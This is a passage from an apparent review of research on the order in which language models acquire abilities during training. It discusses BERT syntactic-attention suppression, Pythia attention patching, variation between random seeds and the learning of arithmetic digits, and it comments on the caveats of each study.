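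$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

States spread evenly over five directions have an effective rank of 5. In every model, effective rank collapsed within the first 200 steps and later recovered. For the four hard tasks, effective rank changed before accuracy did in all cases at the two smallest model sizes and in 75% of cases at the next two.

This advance signal did not appear in Pythia. The initial collapse did, but in the 160-million-parameter model the effective rank for a given task lagged behind performance, and in the 410-million-parameter model the results varied from task to task. Billa's explanation is that the small networks trained on exactly the tasks he tested, while Pythia trained on mixed text with no boundaries between tasks. He also had far fewer test questions for Pythia, as few as 16 for one ability, so noise may have hidden a weak signal.

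Billa's result is compatible with Liu and colleagues'. They used function vectors to relate whole learning curves to one another after the model could do the tasks, whereas Billa looked for a signal before it could. His measure was also poor at predicting fine-grained order in the small networks. It ranked easy tasks against hard ones correctly in 88% of pairs, but the task descriptions are enough to do that. When two tasks changed order between model sizes, it predicted the direction of the change only 26% of the time.

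The table shows when accuracy at the middle difficulty level first rose above 10% and stayed above it for at least five checkpoints. Modular arithmetic means finding remainders after division.

| Parameters | Addition | Modular arithmetic | Sorting | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 9,000 | 44,500 |
| 1.8 million | 8,500 | 12,000 | 7,500 | 56,000 |
| 7.4 million | 7,000 | 8,800 | 6,500 | 47,500 |
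| 25.2 million | 6,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 | 44,500 |
| 85 million | 5,500 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

In the two largest models, modular arithmetic comes before addition, so reaching 10% on this addition test can't be a prerequisite for it there. Addition comes first in the three smallest models, which is consistent with modular arithmetic depending on it but doesn't show that it does. The two largest models also trained with a lower learning rate, so size may not be the whole reason for the change in order. Order is more useful for ruling out a prerequisite than for establishing one, and it rules one out only at the chosen threshold, since a weaker grasp of addition might have been enough to help.

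Models of every size in the table learn multiplication last, usually by a factor of five or more. This is the table's most consistent ordering, and it could simply mean that multiplication is hard.

### Sequential and parallel learning

Recording only when a skill crosses a threshold discards information about when it began to improve. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, distinguish two patterns of learning that can produce the same crossing times. In sequential learning, a complex skill doesn't begin to improve until the model has mastered simpler ones. In parallel learning, all skills improve from the start but at different speeds.

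Suppose two abilities follow the curve $a(t)=1-e^{-rt}$, with r = 0.002 for one and r = 0.0005 for the other. The first reaches 80% at about step 800 and the second at about step 3,200. The order would be the same in every run, even though neither ability influences the other.

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the same Wikipedia text with different random seeds. They used 96 tests, most of which checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a matching ungrammatical one. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the tests. They acquired these 64 abilities in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74. However, performance on 95% of the tests had begun to improve within the first 300 steps, so learning was parallel by the researchers' definition.

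Evanson and colleagues also used a relative definition of acquisition, the time a model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on a test. This gave much better agreement than Liu and colleagues' relative thresholds did, probably because the 48 models differed only by seed and had similar final scores, and because Evanson and colleagues left out tests on which the models never beat chance.

However, a test score can start rising before the ability it is meant to measure has begun to form. In some tests, the models had to give the correct form of a verb separated from its subject by another noun, as in "The cat of the lady is hungry". Both nouns here are singular, so matching the verb to the nearer one also gives the right answer. When the two nouns differed in number, the models never beat chance on the most complex sentences. Their apparent progress on these sentences came from matching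 the verb to the nearer noun. The models also favoured plural verbs early in training, which raised scores on some questions and lowered them on others.

The curves for Liu and colleagues' composites can look sequential even if the underlying learning is parallel, because exact scoring gives no credit for a half-right answer. Researchers need scores that register partial progress to tell the two apart. Even if those scores show both abilities starting early, progress on one may still speed up the other.

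### Hierarchies inferred from finished models

Other research looks for structure in the scores of finished models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports a factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities. Three factors accounted for much of the variation: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. All three increased with model size, which makes it hard to tell whether two abilities are related or large models are just better at both. A 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that existing methods don't separate size from ability well enough.

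Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to go from correlation to causation. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores on six benchmarks, and compared models that developers had fine-tuned from the same base model. This removes differences between the base models themselves. Their equations are

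$$\mathbf{x}=G\mathbf{z},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j<i}w_{ji}\,z_j+s_i$$

where **x** is a model's benchmark scores, **z** its hidden abilities, $w_{ji}$ the influence of ability j on ability i, and $s_i$ everything else that affects ability i. From four base models they inferred a chain that runs from general problem-solving through following instructions to advanced mathematics.

The chain follows from the data only under strong assumptions. Benchmark scores must be weighted sums of the hidden abilities, with the same weights G for every base model. The abilities must influence one another linearly, without loops, and in the same order in every base model. The other influences on each ability, $s_i$, must be nearly independent of one another. This last condition is doubtful, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on instructions may well add mathematics problems to the same data. Jin and colleagues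 also acknowledge that their method presumes a causal link between every pair of abilities, although two abilities might be correlated without either affecting the other.

Parts of the chain proved fragile in the researchers' own checks. They left out a fifth base model because the fit was better without it. When they added two other base models to the original four, the link from following instructions to mathematics held, but the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions.

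They also tested this directly. If following instructions improves mathematics, fine-tuning a model on instructions alone should raise its mathematics score. The table gives accuracy before and after this fine-tuning. They did not use Gemma to infer the chain.

| Base model | Following instructions | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
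| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Only the Qwen models improved at mathematics, and they were not the models that improved most at following instructions. Jin and colleagues suggest that part of Qwen's gain may come from giving answers in the required format. An answer in the wrong format scores nothing, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

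An inferred link of this kind describes what happens when developers modify a model after its main training. It doesn't show which ability the model learned first during that training, or whether learning one required the other.

### Frequency and difficulty

Evanson and colleagues give two explanations for a consistent order that don't involve dependency. Some constructions are more common in the training text, and some are intrinsically simpler. Both explanations apply to "WRITING". Ordinary text contains "writing" far more often than "WRITING", so a network that learned each word separately, starting with the common ones, would acquire the simple task before the composite. The composite also takes two operations instead of one. These differences in frequency and complexity would hold for all models trained on similar text, so the models would learn the tasks in the same order.

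Frequency in the text can't be the only influence on when a model acquires an ability. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text, but gave them different training beforehand. One model first trained on formal logical derivations. It reached an average of 80% on 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model with no earlier training, and finished at 87.4%, while the other model finished at 77.3%. A third model, first trained on a similar amount of sorting and set problems, finished at 76.8%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But logical derivations exercise many abilities at once, and an average over 17 tasks doesn't show which of them helped with which task.

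A more direct test would hold difficulty fixed and change frequency. A researcher could add many capitalised "-ing" words to the training text, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model still learns "WRITING" after "writing". If the order reversed, the original order would have been a result of the text, not evidence that the model needed one ability to learn the other.

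## Blocking or supplying a suspected prerequisite

The order in which abilities appear can't alone establish that one is a prerequisite for another, so some researchers intervene in training. Chen and colleagues stopped a suspected prerequisite for English grammar from forming and found evidence of both dependency and competition in the same network.

### Attention between grammatically related words

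Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer. The training program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the network learns to predict them from the text on both sides. If the hidden word in "The bird builds ugly nests" is "nests", the best clues are the words grammatically linked to it: the verb "builds", which takes it as an object, and the adjective "ugly", which describes it. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in one kind of link, so one head may connect nouns with their adjectives and another may connect verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

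Chen and colleagues scored it by treating each sentence as a tree in which every word except the root has one parent. Here "builds" is the parent of "nests", and "nests" is the parent of "ugly". A head's predicted parent for a word is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. For each type of link, they kept the head with the most accurate predictions. The score is the share of words whose parent these heads identify correctly, measured on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal.

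A separate test, called BLiMP, measured grammatical ability. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

In ordinary training, the attention structure formed abruptly while the loss was falling steeply. Grammar scores began to rise steeply soon afterwards, once the structure had levelled off. The order was the same in all three seeds, and also when the researchers replaced both accuracy scores with continuous ones.

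### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test whether grammar depended on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma_{ij},\qquad \gamma_{ij}=\max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}+\max_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss on the hidden words, D(i) is the set of words whose parent is word i, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word i to word j in head h. The maximum runs over all heads in all layers. If any head strongly connects "ugly" and "nests", γ for that pair is large. A positive λ penalizes such connections and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards them. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links.

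The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Language understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
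| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The baseline typically assigned the right word a probability of about 17.0%, the promoted model 9.2%, the suppressed model 13.3% and the briefly suppressed model 17.4%.

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score from 0.74 to 0.67, and the abrupt rise in grammar never clearly occurred. This fits the counterfactual definition of a prerequisite. Chen and colleagues also made the structure form earlier or later, and the rise in grammar still came after it. A shared cause such as word frequency could explain a fixed order in ordinary training, but it wouldn't explain why the rise in grammar shifts when the structure's formation does.

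However, the dependence is only partial. The suppressed model still scored 0.67 on grammar, which is about 70% of the baseline's advantage over guessing, and the gap of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues describe the structure as necessary for handling complex grammar, but acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of it.

Promoting the structure did not improve grammar beyond the baseline. In the promoted model, grammar began to improve rapidly before the structure had finished growing. Chen and colleagues infer that the structure may only need to reach some threshold, after which more of it doesn't help.

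### Signs of a competing strategy

The suppressed model's loss also fell abruptly, beginning around step 6,000, earlier than the baseline's. For a short time, the suppressed model predicted hidden words better than either the baseline or the promoted model. Since penalising the attention structure improved predictions at this stage, the structure is probably not purely helpful. Chen and colleagues conclude that it normally hinders another strategy, which the penalty let the model learn sooner.

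They looked for this strategy by testing predictions from passages of different lengths. The suppressed model improved first on the longest passages and later on shorter ones, and at first it improved faster than the baseline. Its heads also put less of their attention on nearby words. The model seemed to draw on the general content of a passage instead of local grammar. This description is plausible, but no one has identified a circuit that carries out the strategy.

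The early fall in loss occurred during warm-up, the first 10,000 steps, when the training program gradually raises the learning rate (the size of the weight changes). All the models had the same warm-up, so it can't explain why the fall came earlier under suppression. But the rising learning rate could have affected the shape of the loss curve, so the break at step 6,000 is weaker evidence that a distinct strategy began there.

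Brief suppression gave further evidence of competition. The model whose penalty was lifted at step 3,000 acquired the attention structure sooner and more strongly than the baseline did, and its loss at step 100,000 was 1.75, against 1.77 for the baseline. The two strategies may therefore compete at one stage of training and support each other at another. Chen and colleagues suggest that what the model learns during suppression gives it better features for building the structure.

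The gain was small, and Chen and colleagues chose the 3,000-step release because it gave the lowest loss among the release times they tried. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit. By step 300,000, both models had a loss of 1.55 and the difference was no longer significant, so the evidence supports only a temporary speedup in learning.

Permanent suppression did more lasting harm. At step 300,000, the suppressed model scored 0.62 on grammar, compared with 0.75 for the baseline. Its GLUE score had almost caught up, at 0.73 against 0.74. The remaining deficit therefore seems to be more in grammar than in general language ability, though the standard error on each grammar score was 0.05.

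### Release times and critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of training in which a network must learn something if it is to learn it easily or well. Chen and colleagues tested for one by removing the penalty at different times:

- When they removed it well before the early fall in loss, the attention structure formed and the model did well.
- Removing it during that fall produced the worst models on every measure.
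- Removing it later prevented the abrupt growth of the structure, but did less damage to loss and test scores.

By step 100,000, models whose penalty was removed late had trained for less time without it, so Chen and colleagues also compared models 50,000 steps after removal. They found the same overall pattern. They suggest that changing the loss while a network is reorganising itself is especially harmful.

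It is less clear whether this is a critical period, and the paper gives conflicting answers. The main text says that the early transition may end a critical period. One appendix says that the term doesn't apply because the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty ends, but this immediate learning happens only after brief suppression, not after long suppression. Another appendix says that the critical period doesn't persist in longer training, but that comparison concerns the model whose penalty ended at step 3,000, which had acquired the structure anyway.

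In image recognition, a critical period can depend on the training settings. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated an influential experiment by Achille and colleagues. He trained a network on heavily pixelated pictures for a varying number of epochs (passes through the training data), and then on clear pictures for 160 more. The network ended up less accurate than one trained only on clear pictures, also for 160 epochs.

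In this set-up the learning rate shrank by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of pixelated pictures, it had fallen to less than 5% of its starting value, so the network could change only slowly when the clear pictures arrived. Pawlak reset the learning rate at the switch and almost closed the gap. In a related test, he first trained the network on only 1,000 clear pictures. The reset then removed the gap completely, so the early training had not made later learning impossible.

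A shrinking learning rate is less likely to explain the BERT result. Chen and colleagues planned their schedule for a million steps, so at step 100,000 the learning rate was still about 91% of its peak. If a late release prevented the attention structure from forming, the obstacle was probably what the network had already learned. Nobody has tested whether a large temporary increase in the learning rate would overcome it.

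*Lost but not erased* (2026) makes a similar case for early learning in speech models. The models were trained on one language and then only on another. Early exposure left lasting internal structure even where no measurable skill in the first language remained, although the models' capacity to change stayed fixed. The paper suggests that early structure becomes hard to replace because later learning comes to depend on it. If so, dependency can itself produce a critical period. But the lasting structure doesn't by itself show that later abilities rely on early learning.

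### What else the penalty may disturb

Grammatically linked words are often close together in the text. In "ugly nests", penalising attention between the adjective and its noun also penalises attention between adjacent words. This could damage predictions that have little to do with grammar, and it could explain why the suppressed BERT relied more on distant text. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may affect something closely associated with syntactic structure instead of the structure itself. A useful control would penalise attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart. If this reduced grammatical performance just as much, the case for a specifically syntactic prerequisite would be weak.

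Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a version of the penalty to a different kind of model, a two-layer GPT-2 that predicts the next word from the preceding text. They compared λ = 0.001 with a penalty ten times as strong. The attention structure appeared briefly and then faded almost to nothing under the weaker penalty, and barely formed under the stronger one. From the point where the structure would normally have appeared, the unpenalised model had the best BLiMP scores and the strongly penalised model the worst. This dose–response pattern supports Chen and colleagues' result, but a stronger penalty would also do more damage to anything else it affected, so the missing control is still a problem.

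Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well a language model predicts human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so a model's probabilities can help estimate reading times. The fit improved during training until about when specialised heads formed, and then often got worse. Suppressing the syntactic heads generally improved the fit at the end of training. By the counterfactual definition, the growth of these heads competes with the model's fit to human reading times.

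Switching off individual heads in trained models did not reliably restore the fit to reading data. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore suggest that the heads change later training in a way that removing them afterwards can't undo. When they suppressed the heads, the results varied between collections of reading data, and some decline in fit usually remained. Penalising heads that copy repeated sequences affected the fit less consistently.

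*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) extends suppression to models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters using a different method, HAPAX. This method omits the loss on selected tokens so that copying an earlier sequence no longer helps to predict the tokens still included in the loss. It avoids some of the side effects of penalising attention weights, but it also removes part of the training signal, which could slow other learning.

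None of these experiments separates what a network needs to learn grammar from what it needs to use it. A permanently suppressed network lacks the attention structure at both stages. The distinction matters because syntactic heads have limited influence in at least one trained model. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that connect verbs with their subjects. The model was given sentence beginnings such as "The woman by the window is", and the study compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window.

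Their scale runs from about 0, where the model behaves as though the window were the subject, to about 1, where it behaves as though the woman were. Ordinary GPT-2 averaged 0.94. When they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still usually favoured the right subject. Redirecting the four heads did not have a reliably larger effect on this measure than redirecting four random ones, but it did have a somewhat larger effect on a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words.

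Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations, both compatible with Chen and colleagues' result. Information about the subject may also travel through other parts of the network, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and remained after becoming less important. They could not test the second explanation because the public release of GPT-2 has no intermediate checkpoints. They also studied only 48 sentences of one grammatical form.

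### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The opposite test supplies the missing part. Baherwani and colleagues did this with the Pythia models on four tasks: finishing a repeated string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying an indirect object. In the last task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and says that John gave something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient.

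For each run that learned a task, the researchers took the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top choice, along with the checkpoint before it, and ran the same prompt through both. They then replaced only a head's attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. The head's original output was SV, where S holds the attention weights and V holds the information available from each token. The replacement changed the output to S′V, where S′ holds the later checkpoint's weights and V still comes from the earlier checkpoint.

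They tried this on one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much it raised the probability of the right answer, and then replaced the weights in up to 16 of the top heads at once. They first excluded any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position. Such heads often act as sinks, attending to that token when they have nothing useful to retrieve.

In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right answer on the number string jumped from near zero to about 0.6. An accompanying article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), reports that copying the attention patterns of two heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of this gain. One head had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy. Replacing more heads raised the probability further on the other tasks as well, so the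 ability relied on several heads at once.

The earlier checkpoint could apparently use the right information once its attention pointed to the right place. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. Their conclusion is convincing for the copying task, because the rest of the computation is simple, but less so for the indirect-object task. One important head attended mostly to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" afterwards. Copying the later pattern into the earlier checkpoint therefore also supplies the choice between the two names, which is most of the task. The earlier checkpoint may have been unable to make that choice itself.

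The method is also partly circular, because Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on one prompt and then measured their combined effect on the same prompt. They checked whether other copying prompts would lead them to select the same heads. In seven runs at the largest size, the heads selected for all prompts averaged 23% of those selected for any prompt, compared with about 5% for random selection. The heads were therefore partly shared across prompts, but much of each set was specific to a prompt.

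### Supplying attention during training

Patching a checkpoint shows what the network could do with better attention at that moment, but testing whether better attention would have made the network learn the ability sooner requires intervening during training. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, using a one-layer, single-head transformer in which they could both help and hinder the suspected prerequisite.

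The main task was to add neighbouring numbers and give the remainder after division by 17. For the input 3, 9, 12, the output is 3, 12, 4. The first output copies the first input, the second is 3 + 9, and the third is 9 + 12 = 21, which leaves 4. The network soon learned to copy the first number, but made little progress on the sums for some time and tended to repeat the same output. Its loss then fell suddenly. Attention to the correct inputs had been growing gradually while the loss was still flat, so the network had made some progress that the loss curve did not show.

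Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the network learn faster, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn much more slowly. They then copied the attention settings from a fully trained network into a new one, kept them fixed and trained the remaining parts from random weights, which removed the long flat stretch. The stretch remained when they instead supplied the trained embeddings, which represent the input tokens, or the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

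These last two comparisons make the result more specific than most. Only attention shortened the plateau by a large amount, which suggests that the benefit did not come merely from having less left to learn. In this small system, correct attention meets the counterfactual definition of a prerequisite, at least in the sense that learning is much slower without it.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the same idea on two artificial tasks. In the first, the input is a row of 16 binary digits, and each output digit depends on whether a fixed subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones. When each subset had three members, the loss fell in separate jumps, and the one jump they examined in detail corresponded to two attention heads starting to attend to the right inputs for one output. When each subset had eight members, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the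 task in under 1,000 steps when they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions.

There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The task was hardest when the number of possible subsets was greatest, and it became easier again with larger subsets. This suggests that training works somewhat like a search through possible attention patterns. Adding heads helped, perhaps because each head adds another chance of finding a useful pattern.

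The second task was a cellular automaton, in which each cell in a row updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The required attention pattern is simple, but longer rows make it harder to find. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

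Learning an attention pattern is a prerequisite for a transformer on these tasks, but the bottleneck depends partly on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions through learned weights instead of attention, learned the binary-digit task roughly ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automaton.

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for natural text in advance, so researchers can't supply it in the same way. Baherwani and colleagues tried to encourage useful patterns indirectly, by training 160-million-parameter models on nested brackets or cellular automata before any text. The models then tended to learn sooner how to complete repeated words, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent benefit for continuing numbered lists. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment used only four seeds and the initial training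 data could teach many things besides attention.

### Early, late or never

Among smaller Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds, some learned the number string early, some learned it late, and some had not learned it by the end of training. Overall loss barely reflected these differences, since runs of the same size reached similar values.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the ten-seed collection, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The two results are compatible because averages over many questions can hide changes in individual abilities. Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability with a single prompt, but also found that the jump came at different times for different prompts on the same task. All ten of the largest models completed the main number string, but only seven also completed every other copying prompt. Some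 of the apparent randomness is therefore in when a model solves a particular prompt, not in when it learns a general skill.

Larger samples of seeds show how much outcomes can vary. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different answers for sentences such as "My unicorn that does sing doesn't move", where the first auxiliary is not the main one.

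Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on such sentences, but some with the same architecture and mixture of training data learned the other rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but which of the two competing rules they learned depended on the seed.

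Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They randomly reinitialized its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time retraining the model on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the retrained models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some still failed, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. A single run at 10% could easily lead a researcher to either conclusion about whether the data were sufficient.

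Random variation between runs also affects experiments on prerequisites. Suppose an ability appears in half of all runs, and suppressing some structure makes no difference to it. A researcher who trains one ordinary model and one suppressed model will still find the ability only in the ordinary model a quarter of the time. With three runs of each kind, the chance that all the ordinary models have it and all the suppressed models lack it is 1 in 64. Three runs of each kind can therefore provide fair evidence for a large and consistent effect, such as the disappearance of BERT's attention structure, but they are much less informative about small differences in average scores.

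Researchers can also test for a prerequisite without intervening, by comparing runs with different seeds. If A is a prerequisite for B, runs that acquire A late should also acquire B late, and runs that never acquire A should never acquire B. Chen and colleagues made a related comparison across 25 finished BERT models from another project and found that the strength of the attention structure did not correlate with grammar scores or loss.

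This counts against the idea that more structure means better grammar, but not necessarily against dependency. All 25 models may have had enough structure for grammar, so further differences would not matter. The timing of the two changes would be more informative than their final strength, but only five of the 25 runs had public intermediate checkpoints, and these were too far apart to date the changes precisely.

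## Dependence and interference between subskills in arithmetic

In arithmetic, researchers know exactly which steps an answer requires, and they can remove the training signal for one part of the answer while keeping the rest. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, used this to test whether a network has to learn one digit of a sum before it can learn another. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.)

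### Adding four numbers

The main model was a transformer with 10.63 million parameters, trained on a million sums such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The numbers being added were chosen at random from 0 to 999, and every character was a separate token. Each digit of the answer was treated as a subskill, measured by how often the model got it wrong. For the last three digits, guessing at random gives an error rate of 90%.

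A person doing this sum by hand starts on the right, because each column needs the carry from the column before it.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 2 + 2 + 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 0 + 8 + 0 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 1 + 3 + 9 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models learned the digits in the opposite order, from thousands to units. To test whether this was because the models wrote the thousands digit first, as people do, Zhao and colleagues trained others to write the answer backwards, as 0471. These models still learned the thousands digit first, and they took longer overall. The learning order was also the same with other seeds, with two further arrangements of the output digits, and with the digits of each input number reversed.

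The thousands digit is easy to approximate. In the sum above, the hundreds digits add up to 16 and the carry from the tens can be at most 3, so the thousands digit must be 1. Over all such sums, adding only the hundreds digits gives the right thousands digit about 85% of the time. The units digit needs no carry and depends on only four input digits, but it can't be approximated from just some of them. Even when three of the four are known, the fourth could make the result any digit from 0 to 9. With two other methods of encoding token positions, the models had still not learned the units digit after more than two million steps.

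The wrong answers were numerically close to the right ones, which also suggests approximation. Zhao and colleagues plotted the errors at several stages. The plots span 800 on either side of zero for the first 2,000 steps, but only 20 at around step 60,000.

Models don't always learn the leading digit first. When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the digits of the answer from both ends at once. In 345901 × 8 = 2767208, the final 8 depends only on 1 × 8, and there are only 100 such pairs of digits to learn. The models seem to learn first the digits that are easiest to predict from a small part of the input.

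Other studies disagree about which digits models learn first when there are only two numbers to add. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the units digit quickly reached the lowest loss. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that a one-layer transformer learned the units digit fastest. But *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports that higher digits came first. Gopalani and Hu found that models writing reversed answers learned the leading digit (the final carry) while the loss was still on its plateau.

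The number of operands can't explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues also saw models learn the leading digit first when adding two numbers. Depth doesn't obviously explain it either, since Gopalani and Hu mostly used models with one or two layers. For now, "highest digit first" is a reliable finding about one family of set-ups, but we can't assume that transformers generally learn addition this way.

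### Why one digit might make the next learnable

Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information measures how much X reveals about Y for someone who already knows a third quantity Z:

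$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_z p(z)\sum_{x,y}p(x,y\mid z)\,\log\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

Let $a_1,a_2,a_3$ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of the first number, and $e_0,e_1,e_2,e_3$ the digits of the answer from thousands to units. Zhao and colleagues prove that the mutual information $I(a_1;e_0)$ is positive, while $I(a_i;e_j)=0$ for each of the last three output digits. The first number's hundreds digit therefore gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer, but none of its digits alone gives any information about the other three.

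Knowing a carry changes this. If $c_{i-1}$ is the carry out of column i, then $I(a_i;e_i\mid c_{i-1})>0$. For example, if the carry out of the hundreds column is 0, the column's total is at most 9. If the first number's hundreds digit is 9, the other three must then be 0 and the answer's hundreds digit must be 9. If the carry is unknown, a 9 in the first number is equally compatible with every hundreds digit in the answer.

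On this account, learning the thousands digit leads the model to represent the carry out of the hundreds column, which makes the hundreds digit learnable. To get the hundreds digit right, the model needs the carry out of the tens column, and representing that carry makes the tens digit learnable. The units digit becomes learnable in the same way. The model would first estimate a column's carry and only later learn its digit, whereas a person gets both together from the column's total.

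Zhao and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions during training. For each digit, the mutual information rose to its level in the training data at about the time the loss fell. This is weak support, because a model that predicts a digit correctly will reproduce the mutual information in the data however it learned to make the prediction. They acknowledge that the measurements also don't directly identify an internal representation of the carry.

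### Randomising a digit

In a stronger test, Zhao and colleagues kept the model from learning the thousands digit by replacing it in every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3, while leaving the other three digits correct. They then did the same with other digits, using random values from 0 to 9 for those in the reversed format.

| Digit made random | Reversed answers | Ordinary answers |
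|---|---|---|
| Thousands | No lower digit learned | No lower digit learned |
| Hundreds | Tens error stayed above 20%, units not learned | Tens and units learned about five times later |
| Tens | Units learned | Not reported |
| Units | All higher digits learned | Not reported |

When the thousands digit was random, accuracy on the lower digits stayed near chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, whereas a random units digit did not impair the higher digits. The dependency ran from left to right, opposite to the direction of carries.

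Randomizing the thousands digit in the training answers keeps the model from learning that digit, but it also adds noise to training. Because the model can never predict the random digits, the loss on them stays large, and the resulting gradients push the weights used for all the digits in arbitrary directions. This noise could stop the model from learning the other digits even if none of them depended on the thousands digit.

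In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues restored the correct answers, written in reverse, and set the loss on the thousands digit to zero. This removed the training signal for that digit without adding noise to the gradients for the others. Error on the three lower digits still stayed near 90% throughout 800,000 steps, so noisy gradients are not needed to explain the failure.

In the reversed format, the model writes the thousands digit last, so it can't refer to that digit while working out the others. Learning to predict the thousands digit must instead help by making the network build something internally that it also uses for the lower digits, and the carry is a good candidate. In this set-up, learning the thousands digit meets the counterfactual definition of a prerequisite.

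The pattern is less clear for the lower digits. In ordinary answers, a random hundreds digit delayed but did not prevent learning of the other two. The tens digit took 125,000 steps instead of roughly 25,000, and the units digit took 200,000 instead of roughly 40,000. The tens digit wasn't a prerequisite for the units digit. Perhaps a model can learn the same carry from more than one place. The carry out of the units column sometimes changes the hundreds digit too, by pushing the tens column over a multiple of ten, so a model trained with random tens digits could still learn something about that carry from the hundreds digit. No experiment has tested this.

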